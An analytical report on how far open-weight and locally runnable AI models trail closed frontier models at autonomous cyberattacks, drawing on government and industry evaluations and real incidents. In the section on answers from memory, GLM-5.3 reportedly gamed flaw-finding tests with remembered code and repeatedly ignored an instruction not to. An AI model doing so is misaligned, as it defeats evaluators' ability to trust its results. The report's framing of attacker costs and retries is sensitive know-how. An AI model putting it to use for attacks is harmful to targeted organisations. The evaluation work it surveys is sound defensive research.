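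GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion parameters. At 4 bits each, they take up 375 GB, so the weights alone would need twelve 32 GB gaming cards. GLM-5.3 followed in August and is the same size because its developer, Z.ai, built it on the same base model (noze, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Kimi K3's download would fill 49 such cards. It uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for any one token, but different tokens need different parameters, so the machine has to store them all. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre cards at 8 bits per parameter for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). A home computer can run only much smaller models, so it trails the frontier by more than the lags below.

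### Seventy short tasks and one long attack

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open-weight and closed models on short tasks and on cyber ranges. The 70 short tasks each test a particular skill, such as attacking a website, breaking weak cryptography or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI sorts them by the experience a person would need. Eighteen require a technical background but little security experience, 25 require one to three years in security, 19 require three to ten years, and eight require more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

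The 32-step attack would take an expert about 20 hours. It runs on The Last Ones, a range with about 20 machines in four subnets, and the agent has to steal data from a protected internal database. According to TechInformed, the agent starts with reconnaissance and an attack on a web application, then steals passwords, moves between machines, reverse-engineers software and compromises the system the company uses to build and distribute its own programs. The later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so an agent that reaches step 16 has done much less than half of the work.

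Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit for a short task. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's study of seven earlier models, found that progress rose with the logarithm of the number of tokens, with no observed plateau. On that pattern, going from 10 million to 100 million tokens adds about as many steps as going from 1 million to 10 million.

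### Four months or seven

To measure a lag, AISI finds the closed frontier model that scored about the same and counts the months between the two releases.

| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
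| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |

In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four levels of the short tasks. On The Last Ones, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 at first and reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, but it stalled around step 11, while Opus 4.6 went further.

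AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence for two reasons. It has only a few ranges, compared with 70 short tasks, although results on its other ranges were broadly similar. Also, how far an agent got doesn't show why it stopped. The agent may have lacked the skill for the next step or been unable to keep such a long job going.

The lags are also coarse, because they are measured from the release dates of actual models. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on one test and Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on the other. No Claude Opus model came out between those two, so a fairly small change in GLM-5.2's range score could have moved the estimate by three months. AISI says it did not tune its setup for the open-weight models, which probably makes them look slightly weaker than they are.

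### Kimi K3 completes the network once

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together shortly before Moonshot published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. Kimi K3 completed all of them in one of ten attempts.

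Four closed models available to the public had already done so, the best of them in six and seven attempts out of ten. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%. If the rate is 10% and attempts are independent, twelve attempts would give a 72% chance of at least one success. An attacker could make that many in a network like this one, where nobody is watching and an alarm has no consequences. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, vulnerable and weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. They also point out that the range's designers deliberately included an attack path, which a real network may not have.

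The evaluators switched off the US models' outer layer of safeguards, which stays on in the public versions. The comparison with those models therefore measures ability, not what a customer could get them to do.

### Why the two tests give different lags

GLM-5.2 doesn't match the same closed model on short tasks and long chains, so the two don't measure exactly the same ability. Small errors compounding over a long chain can't fully explain the difference, because they compound for closed models too.

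But a long chain can expose differences that short tasks are too blunt to detect. If an agent's success rate per step is again a constant *p*, with no recovery from failure, the average number of steps it completes, out of 32, is:

*p* × (1 − *p*³²) ÷ (1 − *p*)

| Average steps completed | Implied success per step | Implied share of complete runs | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (GLM-5.2) | 92.3% | 8% | – |
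| 17 (Kimi K3) | 95.8% | 25% | 1 of 10 |
| 28.5 (leading US models) | 99.3% | 80% | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best models |

On this calculation, GLM-5.2 trails Kimi K3 by 3.5 percentage points per step, and Kimi K3 trails the leading models by another 3.5. AISI's short tasks could easily fail to show a difference of that size, because a success rate near 60% over 350 attempts (five at each of 70 tasks) has a margin of error of about 5 points either way, even if every attempt is independent. Two models can therefore score about the same on the short tasks and still finish many steps apart on the range.

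The formula is too simple. It somewhat overestimates how many runs the evaluators saw completed, perhaps because the later steps are harder, although with ten runs per model the mismatch could be chance. A single obstacle at step 12 could also produce GLM-5.2's average of 11 steps.

Long chains may also need abilities that short tasks hardly test. *CyScenarioBench*, from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, reports that models often write code or analyse a network well as separate tasks, but fail when they have to put such tasks in order, choose between branches or recover from their own mistakes. If developers of closed models have trained more for this kind of work, the lag would be longer on long chains even if open and closed models had equal security knowledge.

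### Building exploits for a browser

Kimi K3 was further behind at building exploits. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the fix, which shows where the flaw is, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. Its score is the share of 16 goals it reaches, from triggering the faulty code to running arbitrary code.

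Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading US models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The US models reached the final stage, where an attacker can run arbitrary code, with 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Neither open-weight model reached it with any of them, so Kimi K3's 32% comes entirely from partial progress.

CAISI combines such results into a single scale of hacking ability. Its method, taken from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model at the same time, so models that took different tests can be compared. A 400-point lead multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so if one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher solves it 91% of the time. On this scale, GLM-5.2 was level with Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, which is consistent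 with AISI's results on short tasks. Its general ability lagged further, at about the level of GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Kimi K3's place on the scale is less certain because it is based on ExploitBench alone.

A four-month lag can mean a large gap in ability when frontier models are improving quickly. In April 2026, two months before GLM-5.2 came out, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. On ExploitBench, CAISI measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview and 21.4% for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 scored 24% in the joint test, so a few points depend on the setup. AISI warned that its lag estimates did not show whether open-weight models would repeat the April jump.

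### GLM-5.3 catches up with Mythos Preview at exploits

Four months later, GLM-5.3 largely settled that question for browser exploits. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as strong at building complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview is. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) gives the underlying counts from ExploitBench, where GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410 (14%). A gap that small could be due to chance. If the attempts were independent, the true difference could be anywhere from about 6 percentage points in Mythos Preview's favour to 3 in GLM-5.3's.

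Z.ai's own ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3 is much higher, at 54.4%, but it gives credit for partial progress, while Anthropic's figure counts only complete exploits. Z.ai's figure is close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, so both scoring methods put the two models near each other.

However, Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai gave the newer Mythos 5 a score of 78.0% on the same test. In a timed test of building attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks in six hours and Mythos 5 completed 247. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws in code and confirm that they are real, GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher, at 84.5% to 83.8%. GLM-5.3 seems about as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but clearly worse at turning them into working attacks.

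On another of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% of 100 randomly chosen tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 did so in none. In one session working alongside Anthropic's researchers, GLM-5.3 found several unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an attack that let a malicious web page read files on the visitor's computer. Kumari's account doesn't make clear how much the researchers contributed, so this result is weaker evidence of what the model can do alone. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, combined two known browser flaws into a working exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention and at a cost of $20.40.

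Anthropic sells closed models and argues for restricting access to the most capable ones, so it has an interest in this comparison. But the US government reached a similar view. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for such work. The institute estimated it was about four months behind the leading US systems, which is about how long after Mythos Preview it came out.

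### Completing whole scenarios

Irregular's CyScenarioBench tests whether an agent can carry out a complete network attack, of which building exploits is only one part. The scenarios are based on real incidents, and the agent has to choose a path through several dependent stages. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 completed none of them. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to complete one. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. In those three, it started from a compromised application, built its own routes to machines it could not reach directly, and repaired its scripts when they broke.

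| Model | Average step in The Last Ones | Complete browser exploits | Irregular's scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 0 of 41 flaws | none |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 0 of 41 flaws | one |
| GLM-5.3 | – | 50 of 410 attempts | 3 of 13 |
| Leading closed models | 28.5 | 20 of 41 flaws | 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 |

The closed models in the last column are OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. They are newer than the closed models in the other two columns, and Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test* notes that they and GLM-5.3 were not tested on identical scenarios. Still, the gap between them and GLM-5.3 is too large for the different scenarios to explain easily.

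"At least once" is a generous way to score. By the same standard, Kimi K3 has "solved" The Last Ones.

The scenarios provide a separate check on the lag for long attacks. The first closed model to succeed was GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Kimi K3 came out seven months later, in July 2026, which matches the lag AISI found for GLM-5.2 on its range. The match may be partly a coincidence, since each estimate depends on which models came out when.

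### Missing skill or a lost thread?

Irregular attributes GLM-5.2's failures mainly to trouble sustaining a long attack. On short, well-defined tasks, its techniques were about as sophisticated as those of GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but all three did better on the long scenarios. GLM-5.2 often finished the reconnaissance or an early exploit and then failed to build on it. AISI's results fit this account, since GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks and over the first 11 steps of the range, and fell behind only later.

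Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly reports that the newer model kept better track of the attack, read the output of its tools correctly and recovered more often from failed approaches. Kimi K3 still trails the best closed models, which Irregular attributes more to weaker reliability and efficiency over long periods than to gaps in basic security knowledge.

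Kimi K3's results on the two government tests also support this. It completed The Last Ones but couldn't build a full exploit for any browser flaw in ExploitBench, so the range evidently doesn't require the most advanced exploit skills. According to noze, Z.ai attributes all of GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 to post-training, the stage after a model has learned from a large body of text, in which it typically practises tasks and learns how to behave. GLM-5.2 completed no scenarios, while GLM-5.3 completed three with the same base model. That suggests GLM-5.2 already had much of the knowledge it needed, although post-training can teach new techniques as well as persistence.

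Some evidence suggests that the models lack the necessary skill. The later steps of the range need more specialist knowledge, and only eight of AISI's 70 short tasks are at expert level, so equal scores on the short tasks are weak evidence of equal skill at the hardest steps. Stalling around one particular step also looks more like hitting a specific obstacle than gradually losing track of the task. On FrontierCyber, Irregular's test of open-ended research on real software, neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3 achieved any of the set objectives.

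The two causes can also look alike from outside, since an agent will fail at a login whether it has forgotten the password or never knew how to obtain it. A tester could separate them by starting GLM-5.2 at step 12 with all the passwords and notes from a successful run. If it then continued without trouble, the stall came from poor record-keeping or planning, whereas if it still failed, it lacked the skill. Until someone publishes a test like this, Irregular's reading is the better supported of the two for GLM-5.2, but it rests mostly on one company's interpretation of its own records.

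### Answers from memory

A model can also do well on a test because it has seen the material before. Irregular planted vulnerabilities in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security reports that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original program can find the planted flaw by spotting the changed lines, without necessarily understanding why they are dangerous, but this method can't find flaws that were already in the original code.

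The 80% includes runs where the remembered code gave the model an early clue and runs where it only supported a conclusion the model had already reached, so it isn't the share of successes that memory alone explains. It also doesn't cover the three completed network scenarios, which were part of a different test. Irregular has seen closed models use remembered code too, so memory also inflates their scores and could make the lag look either longer or shorter than it is.

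Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this, because the code is in the model's parameters. In a further test, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so anyway and reached correct answers that way. A grader that checked only the answers would have counted these runs as successes.

Other tests are exposed to this problem to different degrees. ExploitBench uses published flaws in a famous open-source program, so a recent model may have read about some of them in training. The Last Ones is a network built for AISI's testing, so a model is less likely to remember a solution. GLM-5.2's coding results may reflect the same problem outside security. Z.ai placed the model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding tests, but it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private CAISI test.

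### The newest results

In November 2026, Wired reported an experiment in which the evaluation company Vals had models attack two simulated company networks. One was reachable through a public website. In the other, the agent had to break into one company to reach another. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which only approved partners can use, achieved 81% of the objectives and a DeepSeek model achieved 73%, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*.

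According to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, these percentages are averages over the two networks. On the harder two-company network, OpenAI's model achieved 27 of 31 objectives (87%) and DeepSeek's achieved 21 (68%). If the averages give both networks equal weight, DeepSeek would have been slightly ahead on the easier one, with about 78% to OpenAI's 75%. The open-weight model again fell behind where the attack was longer. Both scores count individual objectives, so they don't measure how often a model completed an entire attack.

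DeepSeek was also much cheaper, at $2 to $3 per attempt against $17 to $46, so an attacker could make 6 to 23 attempts for the price of one. AISI found a similar difference on The Last Ones, where a full run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A low price makes up for some unreliability, but only when the attacker can keep trying after repeated failures. It did not help V4-Pro much on AISI's range, where the model still did worse than Sonnet 4.5.

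Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has roughly 3 trillion parameters, so it is also far too large for a home computer. Moonshot removed hacking material from its training data to avoid publishing weights that would advance the frontier of hacking ability. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, the model scored 81.0%, while a similar version without this filtering scored 90.5%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The filtered model still did better than Kimi K3, so much of its hacking ability seems to come from general skill with code, which Moonshot kept. No outside evaluator appears to have published a network test of Kimi K3.1 Pro by early December 2026, and Moonshot's test doesn't show whether the filtering would stop a long attack any earlier.

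## How far a home computer trails the frontier

A model that fits on a gaming card is probably more than a year behind the best closed models at hacking. The best open-weight models are about six months behind the best closed ones, but they need data-centre hardware. Models small enough for a home computer are perhaps another seven months behind those. Several evaluators have measured the gap between closed and open-weight models on hacking tasks, but the evidence on the gap between large and small open-weight models comes mostly from general benchmarks, which tend to make small models look more capable than they are.

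A home computer trails the frontier by more than large open-weight models do. Flare's *The Age of Autonomous Attacks is Here* puts open-weight models that will run on consumer hardware four to seven months behind the frontier. But AISI measured a lag of that size for GLM-5.2, whose weights would fill the memory of twelve gaming graphics cards.

### Closed models and the best open-weight models

In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on its index of hacking ability, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, had previously estimated that open models lag by 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The two groups reached similar estimates using very different methods.

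Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula that connects a model's ability with the score it should get:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise as ability increases. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates D and α for each benchmark from the scores of many models, then finds the C that brings a model's expected scores closest to its actual ones. The hacking version of the index, the Cyber ECI, adds 34 security benchmarks. A model needs results on at least two benchmarks to be rated. The lag is the time since closed models first reached GLM-5.3's level.

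This method can compare models that took different tests, but the result depends on which tests are used. Epoch AI notes that most of the roughly fifteen benchmarks in an earlier version measured skill at building exploits. A model that builds good exploits but navigates a large network poorly would look closer to the frontier than it is. Epoch AI also rescales the index so that hacking ability appears to grow at the same pace as general ability. The index therefore can't show how fast hacking ability is growing, but the rescaling doesn't affect the lag, which depends only on which earlier model had the same score.

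Lyptus adapted METR's method to measure the length of the tasks a model can complete, where length is the time a human expert needs. It fit a curve of success rate against task length and took the length at which the model succeeds half the time. The study used 291 tasks and ten security experts. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex reached about three hours, and the length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024.

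The lag happens to equal the doubling time, so open models were one doubling behind. When closed models could complete three-hour tasks with a 50% success rate, open models could complete tasks of about an hour and a half at the same rate.

The absolute lengths depend heavily on the test conditions. Using the same general method, Peters (2025) found a length of only six minutes for the best models in June 2025, on five benchmarks with one attempt per task. Going from six minutes to three hours in about eight months would take nearly five doublings, far more than either study's trend allows, so most of the difference must come from the tasks and the set-up. The lag should depend less on test conditions, because they are the same for open and closed models in the same study.

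The token budget matters too. Lyptus found that GPT-5.3 Codex went from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its budget rose from two million to ten million tokens. On the study's trend, that gain equals about ten months of progress, which is more than the lag between open and closed models. If an open-weight model benefited as much, its operator could make up for the lag by running it longer. But Lyptus's result is for a closed model, and a weaker model may use the extra tokens just to repeat its mistakes.

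### Large open-weight models and one gaming card

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models that could run on a single top gaming card, such as an RTX 5090, matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. This estimate already includes the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones. For example, Qwen3 30B-A3B scored 53 on one general index in July 2025, just under eight months after OpenAI's o1 scored 52. None of the benchmarks tested hacking. Epoch AI also warned that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

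Scores that Epoch AI published in 2026 for its general index allow a newer estimate. Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 in March 2025, according to a separate Epoch AI list. Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, had reached 145.8 by July 2025. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a much smaller model that fits a 32 GB card at 4 bits, was released in February 2026, and its hosted version scored 144.9. A large open-weight model therefore matched the closed model's general ability after about four months, and a model that fits one gaming card did so another seven months later.

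These dates are rough because the 90% interval for the small model, 141 to 151, includes both Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.

| Estimate | What it measured | Model compared with the closed frontier | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | general ability | best for one gaming card | 6 to 12 months |
| Lyptus, early 2026 | hacking | open models | 5.7 months |
| From Epoch AI's scores, February 2026 | general ability | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | about 11 months |
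| Epoch AI, May 2026 | general ability | best open-weight models | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

If small models also trailed large ones by seven months in hacking, a home model would be 13 to 14 months behind the closed frontier. On Lyptus's trend, it could then handle tasks about a fifth as long as those the best closed models can handle.

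The lag in hacking appears to be longer than the general scores suggest. Claude Opus 4 scored 143.4 on Epoch AI's general index, slightly below Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Yet in Palisade's experiment, Opus 4 gained full control of the first target in every run, while Qwen3.5-35B-A3B did so in 36% of runs and Qwen3.6-27B, released eleven months after Opus 4, in 58%. The harnesses differed, but the gap in success rates is too large to be chance. On a narrow enough task, a local model can outperform a frontier one, as the 4-billion-parameter model trained for privilege escalation did.

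### The claim that a 4-bit model beat Claude Opus 4.8

Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, seemed to close most of the gap at once. Willison (2026) points out in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that it was one point behind GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters. Artificial Analysis tests models independently of their developers. The previous version, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 38 on the same index. The vendor Qubrid attributes the whole 14-point gain to post-training, because the architecture had hardly changed.

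In *Agentic attacks can now be done at the price of a laptop* (2026), the cyber insurer Resilience writes that Artificial Analysis scored the compressed 4-bit model at 51 on its Agentic Index, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. Resilience describes the ability measured by the index as the specific skill an attacker needs.

Artificial Analysis seems to have tested a hosted model rather than the compressed file, since its *Qwen3.8 27B* lists prices per million tokens and an output speed of 64 tokens per second, and identifies the version by its reasoning setting. The 17 GB file that Resilience refers to is the one Willison ran on home machines. Other tests suggest that 4-bit compression often does little harm, so the smaller file might well score about as high, though that is a guess.

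The other problem is what the index measures. One of Artificial Analysis's agent tests, GDPval-AA, consists of real-world work tasks that a model carries out with access to the web and a command line, according to the company's *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*. Good results show that a model can use tools and keep a job going over many turns, which a hacking agent also needs to do. But an office task doesn't require finding a flaw that nobody has pointed out, and a failed attempt doesn't lock the agent out, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can carry out attacks.

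*Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that Opus 4.8 still led Qwen3.8-27B on the broader Intelligence Index, by 57 points to 52. Readers cannot compare scores from different months, however. HyperAI Super Neural's *Open-Source Small LLMs Reach GPT‑5‑Level Intelligence* reports an Agentic Index score of 55 for the older Qwen3.5-27B in April, four points above Qwen3.8-27B's score in August. Artificial Analysis now gives Qwen3.8-27B only 20 on the Intelligence Index, down from 52, although the model's weights are the same, so the index must have changed. The score of 20 is still far above the current median of 11 for open-weight models with 4 to 40 billion parameters.

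Qwen3.8-27B is an unusually good small model, but its general scores can't show how far it trails the frontier at hacking. The flaw-reproduction tests by García-Carrasco and colleagues are more direct evidence, though they covered much less than a break-in.

### Memory and time for a long attack

GLM-5.3-Flash, the smaller version of GLM-5.3 that built a browser exploit in eight hours, shows why the best open-weight models stay out of reach of a home computer. It has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At 4 bits each, these take up:

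320 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 160 GB

That would completely fill five 32 GB cards, leaving no memory for the context. Fitting the model on one card would mean compressing it to less than one bit per parameter. An operator could buy six cards, but they would cost nearly $15,000 at Epoch AI's 2025 price of just under $2,500 each, not including the rest of the machine. A criminal group could afford that, but the machine would no longer count as a home computer.

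Time looks like an equally hard limit at first. AISI allowed each agent 100 million tokens for its 32-step network. At 50 tokens per second, which is fast for a 27-billion-parameter model at home, that would take:

100,000,000 ÷ 50 = 2,000,000 seconds, or about 23 days

This is an upper bound on the model's computing time, because the model doesn't write most of those tokens. At every turn, the harness resends the record of the attack so far, and the count includes it again. In Artificial Analysis's tests, Qwen3.8-27B took in 9.87 billion tokens and wrote 128 million, or about 1.3% of the total. If the same share applied to an attack, the model would write about 1.3 million of the 100 million tokens, which would take about seven hours at 50 tokens per second.

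A graphics card reads faster than it writes, because it can read many tokens at once but must write them one after another. Even so, reading the other 98.7 million tokens at 1,000 per second would take about 27 hours if the card started from scratch at every turn. In practice, the software can save its work on text it has already read and process only the new part. When the harness shortens the record, some of that saved work becomes useless.

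A full run would therefore take roughly 7 to 36 hours, plus the time the agent spends waiting for its tools. Prices also suggest that a run writes far fewer than 100 million tokens. At GLM-5.3's rate of $4.40 per million written tokens, writing that many would cost $440, but AISI estimated that a full run with GLM-5.3's predecessor cost $46.

Real home machines are often slower than 50 tokens per second. Resilience cites Willison's measurement of 15 to 30 for Qwen3.8-27B, and at that speed the writing alone would take 12 to 24 hours. The model also reasons at length. Pedal Assist Coding found that on a Mac Studio with 64 GB of memory, it took 15 to 20 times as long as Claude Sonnet on some programming work, and a more compressed version was not noticeably faster. Still, a patient operator could complete such a run in days, and a small model is more likely to get stuck partway through the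 network than to run out of time.

### What a smaller model loses

A smaller model's most basic disadvantage is that it stores less knowledge, since fewer parameters can hold fewer facts. Large models rely heavily on stored knowledge, as GLM-5.3 did in the flaw-finding test that Help Net Security describes. A model with 27 billion parameters would presumably have memorized much less code. A harness can replace some of the missing knowledge with reference documents or a library of ready-made exploits, if it selects the right material. Running the model more times doesn't help with this, because every new attempt starts with the same gaps.

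Long context has become less of a problem, since Qwen3.8-27B's full window of about 262,000 tokens should fit on a 32 GB card. But home users often set a lower limit. In *Qwen3.6-27B*, for example, Willison (2026) ran the earlier version with a limit of 65,536 tokens. The harness can partly make up for a short window by keeping notes and summaries. Giving the agent more time doesn't make up for it, since a longer run produces more text to condense.

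Unreliable tool use is easier to repair. The harness can reject a malformed request and prompt the model for another, and if the target doesn't react to errors, the agent can keep trying. Retrying can fix a misplaced quotation mark but not a bad plan. People who use small models every day seem to allow for such limits. Willison (2026) quotes Georgi Gerganov, a developer at an organisation that makes software for running models locally, as saying that he used Qwen3.6-27B for coding almost daily, but only for "small mundane tasks". Besides knowing less, a home model probably also has the trouble with long attacks that Irregular found in GLM-5.2.

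Low speed matters only when the attacker has limited time. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users received the update, for six releases and at roughly $1,000 each. An agent that took 15 times as long might finish after most users had updated. A harness can't make the graphics card faster, but it can reduce the delay a little by cutting unnecessary reasoning.

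A home computer falls furthest behind a data centre in running parallel attempts. After the 17 GB model file and some overhead, a 32 GB card has room for one agent with the full context window, or about six with 65,536 tokens each, which would share the card's speed. Someone renting a hosted model could start a hundred runs at once. One card could do them in sequence, but at a day and a half each they would take five months, so this makes sense only for shorter attacks.

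### Does the lag understate the danger?

The main reason to think so is that old abilities still work on old systems. An attack's success depends on the model and its target, not on how far the model trails others. The travel agency's file-sharing program has had a published flaw for years, and whether the attacking model is six or sixteen months behind doesn't matter to the agency. Qwen3-32B, which broke into 23% of the servers in the test by Luo and colleagues, will do at least as well against the same servers in later years if nobody repairs them.

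Privacy is another reason the effective lag may be much shorter for criminals. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers held back from using the best closed models because the provider could see what they were doing. GLM-5.2 removed that risk for anyone with a server of eight data-centre cards, and a home model removes it for everyone else. Lag estimates compare only capabilities, but a criminal also has to consider that a closed model may refuse to help or its provider may report the attack.

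Resilience adds that retries are free, so a low success rate per attempt is no protection against an agent that can try a thousand times overnight. Retries helped the worm built by Guan and colleagues, though much less on the hardest machines. But a thousand attempts in one night would leave about half a minute for each, in which a model running at 30 tokens per second would write fewer than 900 tokens.

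The lag can also make home models look more dangerous than they are. Many of the tests used to estimate it measure single skills, on which open-weight models do best, and The Decoder notes that AISI's test networks had no active defenders. A home agent that matches a year-old frontier model's score on such a network couldn't necessarily get through a company's monitored network, because the frontier model might not have managed that either.

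A company that uses the newest closed models to find and fix its security flaws gets a head start of about a year over attackers with gaming cards, at least for flaws that only a strong model can find. Many attacks, however, don't depend on AI reaching that level. Resilience cites an estimate by the security firm Mandiant that exploitation in 2025 began on average seven days before a fix was available. A local agent that relies on published exploits can't start such attacks by itself, but it can use an exploit once someone has published it.

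The head start also doesn't restart with each new flaw. Once a model that runs on gaming cards can do what GLM-5.3 did with Firefox's fixes, it can try the same with every later update, and its operator will need only the time the work takes.

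## Open-weight models in real attacks

Attackers have used open-weight models against real targets, but no public report confirms an attack that ran entirely on consumer hardware. In the best-documented case, the attacker used a DeepSeek model through DeepSeek's own online service, and all of the agent's break-in attempts failed. A campaign in autumn 2026 broke into more than 100 company websites for roughly $50 each, probably with another DeepSeek model. The agents that attacked Taiwan's government in July 2026 used a model that nobody has publicly identified. A 2025 program that used a small open-weight model turned out to be a university experiment.

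### PromptLock

In August 2025, the security firm ESET announced the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it called PromptLock. Ransomware encrypts or steals a victim's files and demands payment. ESET (2025) had found samples on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for checking. PromptLock contained written instructions instead of finished attack code, and gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, used them to write new code on each machine. The model has 20 billion parameters and takes up about 10 GB at 4 bits, so it fits on a gaming graphics card.

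ESET wrote that it had not seen PromptLock in an actual attack and thought it was a proof of concept or unfinished work. CyberInsider repeated this caution, but its headline placed the discovery "in the wild", the industry's term for use against real victims. Within days, researchers at New York University recognised the program as their own prototype. They had uploaded it to VirusTotal during routine testing without marking it as academic work, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*. Many people had wrongly taken the samples as proof that someone was using the program.

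ESET's statement that PromptLock used its model locally caused a second misunderstanding, because it sounds as if the victim's computer ran the model. SecurityWeek points out that typical computers lack the resources for this. The requests that ESET observed on the local network might have gone to a relay that forwarded them to a model elsewhere.

*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) started with the attacker already on the machine and excluded privilege escalation and spreading to other machines. The model had to search the files, choose the valuable ones, write code to steal, encrypt or destroy them, and compose a ransom note. It correctly flagged 63% to 96% of sensitive files, depending on the type of machine. A full run took about 23,000 tokens, which a gaming graphics card running at 30 tokens per second could process in 13 minutes at most. A home computer can easily handle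 this part of an attack, but it is a much shorter task than most break-ins.

### The agent failed and its operator succeeded

Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, obtained one attacker's records in July 2026 because the attacker's agent made a mistake. When the attacker told it to start a file server, the agent started one in the folder that held all the operation's files, including target lists and session logs. Andy Piazza, a director at Unit 42, told IT Brew that the team could read the instructions the attacker had given the models.

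The attacker, a Chinese speaker whom Unit 42 places in Zhuhai, combined a DeepSeek model with Hermes Agent, an open-source harness. In a May 2026 session, the attacker set a task, and Unit 42 recovered no human input after that. The agent picked a program with a published flaw, downloaded a public exploit and found 84 servers running the program. One had a vulnerable version, but its settings blocked the exploit. The agent then compared ten families of software and switched to a product with far more installations. It checked about 40 servers and found three with vulnerable versions. The exploit for this product worked only where visitors could use a certain feature without logging in, and none of the three allowed that. The agent searched more than 50 other servers and found none it could exploit.

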